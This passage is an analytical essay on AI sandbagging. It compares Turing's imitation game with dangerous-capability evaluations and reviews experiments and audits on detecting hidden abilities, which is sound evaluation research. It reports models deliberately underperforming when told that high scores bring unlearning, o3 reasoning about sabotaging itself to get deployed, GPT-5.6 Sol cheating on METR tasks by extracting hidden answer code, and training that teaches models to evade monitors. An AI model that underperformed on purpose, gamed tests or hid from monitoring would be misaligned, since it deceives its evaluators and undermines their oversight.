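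Evaluators can correct for refusals because they can see them. They can correct for weak effort by giving a model more time to reason, and OpenAI reports how scores change with reasoning time. Sandbagging is harder to correct for because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest attempt.

### Why evaluators find a low score reassuring

OpenAI uses low scores to argue that its models are below Critical, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. In biology, this level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI chose three tests of biological design as indicators and set a threshold for each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it announced as its flagship in June 2026, scored below all three thresholds. On one test, which involved predicting how well variants of a virus would package, it scored 0.529 out of a possible 1, and the threshold was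 0.600. OpenAI also used outside testers and attempts to misuse the models, and concluded that it did not need to treat any of the models as Critical.

This reasoning works if dangerous models seldom get low scores. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. On her test, a model that has the ability and tries its best still scores low 5% of the time, and a model without the ability scores high 5% of the time. After a low score, she should put the chance that the model has the ability at about 2%.

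Now suppose she believes that half of all models with the ability would fail the test on purpose. The same low score reduces the chance only to 19%. If she believes that all of them would, the chance after a low score is 31%, so the test has told her almost nothing. (The figure rises slightly because a harmless model sometimes scores high by luck, whereas a dangerous one that always fails never does.)

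A high score is still informative even if half of the dangerous models fail on purpose, because it raises the chance that the tested model is dangerous from 30% to 80%. Gan and colleagues warn that a low score on a safety test isn't by itself evidence of low ability, and that its value as evidence depends on what caused the failures.

### The imitation game and the capability test

The judge in Turing's imitation game is trying to identify the machine, whereas a capability evaluation measures what a system can do. The wrong sum 105621 therefore helps Turing's machine in the game but would lower its score on an arithmetic test. By van der Weij and colleagues' definition, giving that answer to the judge isn't sandbagging, because the machine is doing its best at the task the judge is scoring. It would be sandbagging if an examiner were measuring the machine's arithmetic and the machine or its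 builder expected to gain from a low score.

The most important difference between the two tests is that the imitation game's scoring penalises competence, whereas a capability test rewards every right answer. A high score on a capability test disadvantages a model only through how people respond to it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists extra scrutiny, retraining and withdrawal from use as possible consequences.

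If a developer will retrain any model that gets more than ten of 20 test questions right, a model that could get 18 right has to miss eight on purpose to avoid retraining. This makes sense only if avoiding retraining matters more to the model than those eight right answers. If training has shaped a model only to give right answers, it has no reason to miss any. Turing's machine faces no such trade-off, because its deliberate mistake improves its score in the imitation game.

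A high score may also have milder consequences in practice than in experiments that threaten to remove a model's abilities. In biology, the GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests for High, the level below Critical. OpenAI classed them as High and began a limited release with extra safeguards. A developer might still want a low score to avoid the expense and delay, but it is less clear what the model would gain from one.

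The builder of a program for the imitation game knows that a judge will question it, so he can have it make mistakes throughout. A language model, however, answers both evaluators and ordinary users, so to hide a skill only from evaluators, it has to respond to some difference between a test and normal use.

In Turing's game, the builder wants the machine to deceive the judge, and the judge knows that the rules allow it. In developer sandbagging, a person also plans the deception, but the evaluator hasn't agreed to those rules. AI system sandbagging differs more from Turing's example. His machine hides its skill at arithmetic because somebody programmed it to, whereas a sandbagging system would have to come up with the plan itself.

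Finally, the two kinds of concealment require different levels of performance. A machine in the imitation game has to answer about as well as a person, while a sandbagging model only has to stay below the evaluator's threshold, which may be far above what most people can do. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI set the threshold at beating a specialised DNA-design program in 90% of tasks. A model that deliberately held itself to 85% would stay under the threshold, though a judge in Turing's game would recognise it at once as a machine. It would need believable mistakes only if the evaluator looked at its wrong answers as well as its score.

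The argument from Turing's game to sandbagging therefore needs four more premises: the system responds to what happens after the test, has some information about the threshold, recognises the test, and can control its score. Experiments have tested some of these.

### Models told to do badly

In their 2024 experiments, van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave more wrong answers to dangerous questions, though it readily answered them correctly in a control condition where it was told to do so. According to Cacioli, the models did worse on the tests of dangerous knowledge but kept their general performance. An evaluator who compared only their general scores would have noticed little.

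In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute object that this may be ordinary obedience. They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on controls. If a model answers wrongly when researchers tell it to, they write, the result is consistent with the hypothesis that models follow instructions where they can. That would be much less worrying than a model failing on its own initiative.

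Other results fit this explanation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then prompted the models to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more susceptible to these prompts. This agrees with Cacioli's finding that two small models largely ignored a general instruction to underperform.

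These results are a concern even though the models were following instructions. A company that wanted to pass a regulator's test could give the same instructions, and the regulator would get a misleading score. The experiments are good evidence that developer sandbagging is possible, but weak evidence that a model would sandbag without being asked.

### Models told what a high score would cost

Experimenters can make the request less direct by telling a model the consequences of a high score and letting it work out what to do. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, did this in 2024 with multiplication problems. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the model had the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. It also had information that if it got more than 50% of the answers right, its developers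 would not deploy it and would instead use *unlearning*, training meant to remove an ability.

The model did worse with this information than without it. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, it stated that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to answer wrongly, so this is stronger evidence than the first experiment. But Meinke and colleagues had given the model a goal it could pursue only if its developers deployed it, so failing the test was a sensible way to do what they had asked.

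Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested how much sandbagging depends on the wording of a warning. He gave three models access to two files, one with questions and one describing what would happen after the test. In the control version, a *low* score would lead to unlearning, which gave the model a reason to do well. In the plain warning, a score above 50% would lead to unlearning. Another model then repeatedly rewrote the warning to make the tested model do worse, and Chaudhary kept the most effective version.

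The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right with the plain warning, then with the rewritten one. There were 164 programming problems and 600 questions of each other type.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 99.7 → 26.5 | 97.8 → 4.0 | 93.8 → 8.3 |
| School word problems | 94.5 → 17.5 | 93.8 → 39.8 | 93.7 → 23.2 |
| Science and technology | 80.8 → 57.3 | 78.8 → 68.2 | 72.2 → 33.3 |
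| Programming | 86.6 → 86.6 | 87.8 → 54.9 | 86.0 → 0.0 |

The plain warning had almost no effect. The largest drop from the control was 4.4 percentage points, for Llama on arithmetic. These models did not generally sandbag just because they were told that a high score would make them lose an ability. All three were fairly old or small by March 2026, so newer models might react differently.

The rewritten warnings worked very well on arithmetic, where a model that has found the right answer can choose another. GPT-4o-mini scored 4% on these multiple-choice questions, which is below chance and a sign that it was avoiding the right answers. The warnings didn't change Claude's programming score.

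Even when a model's reasoning included a plan to fail, the model often didn't follow it. Chaudhary found that, with the rewritten warning, GPT-4o-mini reasoned about underperforming but still gave the right answer to 78% of the science and technology questions it had answered correctly in the control condition. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that it would choose $25,300 to preserve itself, then submitted the correct answer, $23,000.

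Chaudhary argues that the models weren't merely following instructions. He took 2,419 answers that had become wrong under the rewritten warnings and replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3% of cases, the reasoning he removed had mentioned the evaluation or a plan to fail, and the replacement restored the right answer. His abstract also highlights sandbagging that leaves no trace in the reasoning, but only about three of these 2,419 cases fit that description.

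This shows that the answers depended on the reasoning, but not why the model reasoned as it did. A model that obeyed a persuasive document would also write about the document before answering, and reasoning that contains the correct working should lead to the correct answer. Chaudhary also chose the warnings because they lowered scores, so the results show how much a hostile prompt can lower these models' scores rather than how often they would sandbag in a normal test.

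Summerfield and colleagues suggest a useful control for such experiments, in which the instructions still conflict but the story is innocuous. Their example is a model that must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. For sandbagging, researchers could tell the model that a score above 50% would change the colour of the results page. If its score fell as much as it did under the threat of unlearning, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

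### Models trained to hold back

Researchers can also train a model to conceal an ability. Gan and colleagues mention password-locked models, which Greenblatt and colleagues described in 2024. These models hide an ability until a particular trigger appears. Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to underperform. The researchers know the ability is there and have tied its use to a cue, much as the builders of Maia-2 tied its chess skill to a setting. These models show that training can produce selective failure, but not that ordinary training does.

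In *Propensities Please* (2026), the experimenters give a model a harmless test and tell it that the test stands in for a test of dangerous abilities. They reinforce this claim by training the model further on made-up documents that present it as fact. In the prompt, they then tell the model that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would lead to the removal of its ability to sabotage.

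For the dangerous version of the test, the experimenters use only questions that the same model answered correctly under plain conditions. This is a sensible way to separate sandbagging from ignorance, which is otherwise difficult because nobody knows a model's full ability in advance. A few wrong answers would still prove little, because a model can miss a question it previously answered correctly.

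The prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly. A lower score could therefore be another case of obedience, even if the documents make the threat more convincing. *Propensities Please* claims only to test whether a model tends to sandbag, not to show that it is sandbagging on any particular real test.

### Is there evidence of sandbagging without a request?

The closest case comes from tests that Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. In one, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from a dangerous-capability evaluation after being told that a high score might trigger consequences such as unlearning. Unlike in Meinke's experiment, the model had no separate goal to protect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the model's chain of thought, which includes the question, "Should we purposely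 sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

This is striking because nobody had told the model to fail or given it a reason to want deployment. But o3's reasoning in the same passage also mentions that the task may be a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A model trained on descriptions of AI safety experiments may recognise the scenario and write out the expected plot. The passage alone doesn't show which answer o3 gave or how often it reasoned this way, which is why Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting such examples together with how often the behaviour occurred.

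The information about unlearning was also a kind of prompt. None of the experiments described here shows completely unprompted sandbagging, in which a model works out without any hint from the experimenters that a high score is undesirable and then lowers its score.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, say that models in some experiments score lower than usual when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. But they also say that in real-world use, current systems don't consistently show the abilities needed to undermine human control. Models that do show such behaviour in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

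### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is the usual term for a model's ability to recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model needs evaluation awareness to reserve its mistakes for evaluators, unless the prompt tells it when to make them, as in the experiments above.

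Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have sometimes claimed too much. In one study, models classified transcripts of conversations by whether they came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, but classifying other conversations isn't the same as recognising that one's own conversation is a test. Summerfield and colleagues point out that training a program to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't enable it to tell whether its own computer is indoors.

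OpenAI measured *metagaming*, its word for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This is closer to what sandbagging would require. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to search for such reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought on a set of alignment tests, and found more than in the previous model, GPT-5.5. Some of the tests that produced a lot of metagaming gave the model impossible programming tasks.

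OpenAI also took past conversations with real users and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. Metagaming was extremely rare in these conversations. The model therefore reasoned about grading much more in some artificial tests than in what looked like ordinary use, and a sandbagging model would need to exploit that kind of difference. But metagaming includes harmless reasoning, such as working out what a program must do to pass its tests. A model can also think about how it will be graded while trying to get everything right, as students often do.

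The figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down. In some tests, metagaming became much less common during training, which could mean that the model did less of it or just wrote less of it down. OpenAI also tested whether models could obey instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Such a low rate gives little reason to think that the model could routinely disguise a long plan to fail.

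### Models that cheat to score higher

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated instead of solving the task, which could make its score too high, whereas a general tendency to look incapable would make scores too low. It exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

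METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

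METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, judging from other test results and the long-term trend. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

This is to be expected if training rewards a model for passing automatic checks, because the model can earn the reward without doing the work. It is strong evidence against the idea that today's models hide their competence whenever they are tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the evaluation, so the model was not simply unaware of being in a test, and it still cheated to pass.

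But METR's software tasks carried no threat of unlearning if the model did well. The same model could inflate its score where a high score brings only benefits and lower it where the prompt describes a penalty for doing well. Evaluators can therefore learn more from the cheating about the usual pressure to score high than about what a model would do in a dangerous-capability test.

Cheating can also make a model look less capable than it is. When METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it can't tell whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The 11.3-hour estimate may therefore be too low. This wouldn't be sandbagging, because the model was trying to get a higher score.

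OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication because the evaluation relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers against treating the post as formal independent oversight.

### Does selection for seeming human cause sandbagging?

None of these studies shows that selecting a model for human-likeness makes it sandbag. The experiments used general-purpose models, whose developers mostly reward helpful and correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model to seem human, but they did not test whether it would fail a capability test on purpose.

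Pretending to be human and sandbagging share a skill. A model that can play a teenager who knows little about the world can probably also play a model that knows little about virology. But GPT-4.5 needed only a persona prompt to play the teenager; it did not have to be selected for passing the Turing test.

Decisions about which models to release could also act as a form of selection. Suppose a developer releases models that score low on tests of dangerous abilities and retrains the others until their scores fall. As in the invented breeding experiment, this process can't distinguish models that lack a dangerous ability from those that hide it. But it favours models that seem harmless, and a model could seem harmless without seeming human at all. A real developer also tests far fewer models than the breeder in that example, so selection has fewer variants to act on.

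Some evidence suggests that penalising what a monitor detects can teach models concealment. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to evade oversight can lead models to produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead. METR has a similar worry. It was partly reassured by how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. For the same reason, it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. These models would be hiding misconduct rather than competence, but the process resembles selection by Turing's judge more closely than any of the sandbagging experiments do.

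To test the link directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to seem human and another with a reward unrelated to human-likeness. They could then give both copies the same capability test, with and without a warning that a high score would lead to unlearning. If rewarding a model for seeming human causes sandbagging, the warning should lower the first copy's score more than the second's.

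## Tests that do not reward concealment

Turing's machine gets its sum wrong because a right answer would count against it. Eugene Goostman's builders made it a boy of 13 because judges forgive a boy for knowing little. In the sandbagging experiments, some models missed questions they could answer after reading that a high score would cost them an ability. These cases suggest three conditions that a test must meet if hiding an ability is never to pay:

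1. The score never falls as competence rises.
2. The system gains no marks by being mistaken for something else.
3. A high score brings no consequence that the system or its developer would want to avoid.

A test can break any one of these conditions and still meet the other two. Maia's builders scored chess programs by how often the programs chose the same move as a human player. This breaks only the first condition. A program loses marks for finding better moves than an amateur, although nobody mistakes it for a person. An examiner who gave ten extra marks to every candidate who seemed to be a child would break only the second, since right answers would still raise the score but so would childish spelling. A test of dangerous knowledge breaks only the third if every right answer earns a mark but a high total leads the developer to retrain the model.

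Turing's game breaks the first two, since a machine loses by being more accurate than people and gains by being mistaken for a person.

### Questions with right answers

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test in which a machine could show that it was thinking without pretending to be a person. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) object that a machine in Turing's game has to invent a false identity to answer a question such as "How tall are you?" They also object that the programs in the Loebner contest produced puns, jokes and emotional outbursts, but no "clear and direct answers to questions".

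A judge told Rose, the program that won the contest in 2014, that a car couldn't fit into a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. Rose replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopedia you know", according to the transcript in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication*. Rose had just said that a kitten is bigger than a cat, so it was probably hiding ignorance.

The judge's question is half of what Levesque called a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. If the judge had said "too large" instead of "too small", the answer would have been the car instead of the parking space.

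The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers, so it gets no credit for a joke. A program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the thing mentioned last, will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so on average it will answer half the questions correctly, the same as by guessing. Question writers must also avoid giveaways. They can't use a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant.

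Levesque's test meets the first two conditions. *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) cites an online experiment in which people got 92% of such questions right. Somebody with that accuracy would get 100 in a row right about once in 4,200 attempts. A judge in Turing's game would therefore have good reason to suspect a contestant who managed it, whereas Levesque's test would give that contestant full marks.

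The organisers held a contest in 2016 and offered $25,000 to any program that got 90% right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered. The first round had 60 questions about pronouns in ordinary prose, which are easier to collect than true schemas. The best program got 58% right, while guessing would have got about 45% because some questions had more than two possible answers. Nobody won a prize, and the organisers never held the second round.

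On a standard set of 273 Winograd schemas, the best score by a language model rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that a prize would attract engineers looking for "clever tricks" instead of people interested in understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, concede that he was right, and that a program can solve the schemas without having common sense.

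Some of the sentences were easier than their writers had thought. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer without working out what happened. Annotators found that 37 of the 273 sentences were of this kind. Other researchers also blamed lenient scoring and the knowledge models had absorbed from their enormous training texts.

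According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the schemas had the same problem as the Turing test, because a program could exploit weaknesses in either without human-level intelligence. That's true, but the weaknesses in the schemas only inflated programs' scores, and no program had a reason to get a question wrong on purpose. A test can meet all three conditions and still credit a program with an ability it lacks.

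### Machines that judge each other

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, kept Turing's conversational format but tried to make deception harder. In his *meta-Turing test*, people and machines question one another. A machine passes if the people consistently mistake it for a human and it reliably recognises the same machines that they do.

A program that only dodges questions would make a poor judge. One that asked every player a Winograd schema question might judge well, but Walsh expects that people would notice the habit and realize it was a program. He also suggests conversations of 30 minutes, at least a dozen people and a dozen programs, and a rule that every player must be a college-educated adult or pretend to be one, which would have prevented Goostman from entering as a schoolboy.

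These changes are sensible for keeping out weak programs that rely on good excuses. But a machine must still pass for human, so the test breaks the first two conditions, as Turing's does. The judging task may increase the reward for concealment, because a machine that is good at recognising other machines can use the same signs to avoid detection. It could set the other players hard sums, treat instant right answers as a sign of a machine, and answer hard sums slowly and wrongly itself.

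Walsh notices a related problem. He doesn't ask a machine to recognise other machines that people also take for human. He writes that such a requirement would make the test "oddly non-monotonic", because replacing one program with a better one could make a different, unchanged program fail. His exemption prevents this, but a program can still fail if its own improvement makes people recognise it as a machine.

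His version of the Winograd challenge comes closer to meeting the conditions. Players don't have to pass for human. They answer schemas set by the others and write schemas that people get right and weaker machines get wrong. Writing schemas is hard, and Davis himself managed only about three an hour. The writing task also stops working once every machine in the contest can answer schemas as well as people do.

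### Benchmarks and what follows from them

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. A model that does better than people on a benchmark gets a higher score for it.

Neufeld and Finnestad, in *The Post-Modern Homunculus* (2016), argue that benchmarks can't replace the Turing test. They recall IBM's Watson playing two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and naming Toronto in answer to a clue about US cities. For many viewers the blunder destroyed the impression of intelligence, but Watson still won by a landslide. In their view, an objective marking scheme for intelligence would amount to a machine that can decide whether another machine is intelligent, and nobody has built one. This is a fair objection to using a score to decide whether a machine is intelligent, but an examiner who only wants to know how many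 chemistry questions a model can answer doesn't need such a machine.

Benchmarks can still break the first condition by accident. Suppose the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong about five questions. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95, while one that has memorised the key will score 100. The first model could match that score only by deliberately giving the key's five wrong answers.

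The examiner can correct a faulty answer key, but the third condition depends on how people use the result. A company that wants to advertise its model's knowledge of biology hopes for a high score, but it may hope for a low one if a regulator uses the same questions to decide whether the company may release the model. The model would then benefit from seeming less capable than it is, even though it would lose marks.

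| Test | Score never falls as competence rises | No marks for a mistaken identity | High score has no unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | No | No | Usually |
| Meta-Turing test | No | No | Usually |
| Winograd schemas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark used to advertise a model | Yes, if the key is right | Yes | Yes |
| Same benchmark used to restrict a model | Yes, if the key is right | Yes | No |

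The third condition is hardest to meet in tests of dangerous abilities, where it matters most. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that these tests are widely used to trigger safety plans. If a high score had no consequences, there would be little reason to run the test.

A regulator could require the same safeguards for every model, whatever its score. Nobody would then gain from a low score, but the makers of harmless models would pay for safeguards they didn't need. The regulator could also make the consequences of a high score milder, or fine companies it caught cheating. A fine might deter a company, but it is hard to say what would deter a model, because the evaluator doesn't know which consequences, if any, the model tends to avoid. The evidence that models sandbag without being prompted to is thin, so sandbagging of this kind may be rare,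 but the evaluator can't rule it out from the score.

### Bringing out the best performance

If evaluators can't remove a model's reason to score low, they can try to make a low score harder to produce. *Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a system is capable of. Evaluators might begin by giving the model clearer instructions, more time to reason and better software tools. If the score stays low, they can train the model on a few correct answers and test it again on other questions. A large jump after one or two examples suggests that the model already had the ability, since so few examples can hardly teach it much about the subject.

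An evaluator can use elicitation without knowing why the first score was low, because the same efforts help a model that misunderstood the question and one that was holding back. She should treat a low score as evidence of low ability only after making those efforts.

The value of that evidence depends on how well elicitation works. In the earlier example, the evaluator believed that half of all dangerous models would fail her test on purpose, so a low score reduced the chance of danger only from 30% to 19%. Now suppose that elicitation makes nine in ten of the models that would have failed on purpose do their best, and has no effect on harmless ones. A low score after elicitation then reduces the chance to about 4%, close to the 2% she would reach if no model failed on purpose. If elicitation works on only one in ten, the chance is 18%, almost the same as without elicitation.

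To find out how often elicitation works, researchers need models that are known to be hiding something.

### An audit of five models

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published an exercise in detecting language models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests than they could. The team confirmed this with a trigger that restored the two models' performance. A second team acted as auditors and, without the trigger, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. The tests included science questions, programming, computer-security puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

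In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, question the models freely and examine their internal calculations, but they could not train them. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models of hiding abilities, and the only model they were confident should be deployed was one of the two that were doing so.

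The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half.

The models' answers alone helped very little. Neither reading transcripts nor prompting the models to admit it revealed which ones were holding back. Access to the internal calculations was more useful. Probes trained to recognise signs of deception gave consistently high readings on one of the two models, but they also raised false alarms about honest models, and the auditors didn't trust the readings enough to rely on them.

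Training helped most, and one correct worked example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of a model that was holding back. The auditors found one of the two models this way. They ran out of time before trying it on the test where the other was underperforming, but it worked there too when the researchers tried it afterwards. Training on examples from a different test was less reliable.

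But training also improved some of the honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could memorise the moves of one successful game. The gain from training can also overstate how much a model was hiding. The model that the auditors missed gained about 35 points on the security puzzles after training, but only 13 when the first team used its trigger.

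It is therefore easier to find out what a model can do than whether it was hiding anything. Knowing what it can do may be enough for a decision about safeguards, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection is still important because a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways.

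The exercise is encouraging for elicitation, but two successes with two models are far too few to support a figure like the nine in ten in my example. The researchers built both models from the same Llama model and trained them directly to underperform. A model that chose on its own to underperform might be harder to correct with training, or it might be easier to catch because it would have to reason about what to do.

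The best method, training the model on correct answers, is also the least widely available. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often can't train the models they examine. Even a tester with full access needs correct answers, and for an open-ended task such as a research project, nobody may be able to write them.

### When seeming human is the question

Human-likeness tests are still the right instrument for some purposes, such as measuring imitation. A machine that can add perfectly but answers like an ordinary person is better at imitation than one that always gives the correct sum, and it gets the better score.

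One such purpose is to find out whether people can tell machines from humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayes and Ford complain that the Turing test really measures people's ability to spot impostors. A bank worried about scams wants to measure exactly that ability, which a biology benchmark doesn't measure. The bank could also ask the judges how sure they are, as the encyclopedia suggests for Turing's game. Customers who are unsure whether they are talking to a machine may check before sending money, while those who are confidently wrong probably won't.

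Neufeld and Finnestad argue that only people can decide whether an impersonation has succeeded. This is true almost by definition for the bank, since it wants to know what its customers will believe. A language model can replace the judges to save money. Wang and colleagues used one this way when they trained their imitation users, but they still had people check the results.

The other purpose is to find out how well a model simulates people. Developers who test an assistant on simulated users want those users to misspell words and lose patience as real ones do. Many people would rather play chess against a human than against a program that always beats them, so a program that blunders like a person is useful too. Anyone who wants an accurate simulation has to compare the model's answers with those of real people, as Maia's builders did with chess moves. A judge's verdict isn't enough, because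 a persona that convinces a judge may hardly improve the model's predictions of what people will do.

The third condition also applies to these tests. If a law restricted models that people can't tell from humans, a developer might prefer to enter a clumsy version of its model. Evaluators would then need elicitation to find out how human the model could seem. They need it even when nobody is cheating. A bank that tested GPT-4.5 with only Jones and Bergen's plain prompt might have told its customers that they could usually tell it from a human, but with the persona, judges picked the same model as the human more often than they picked the real people.
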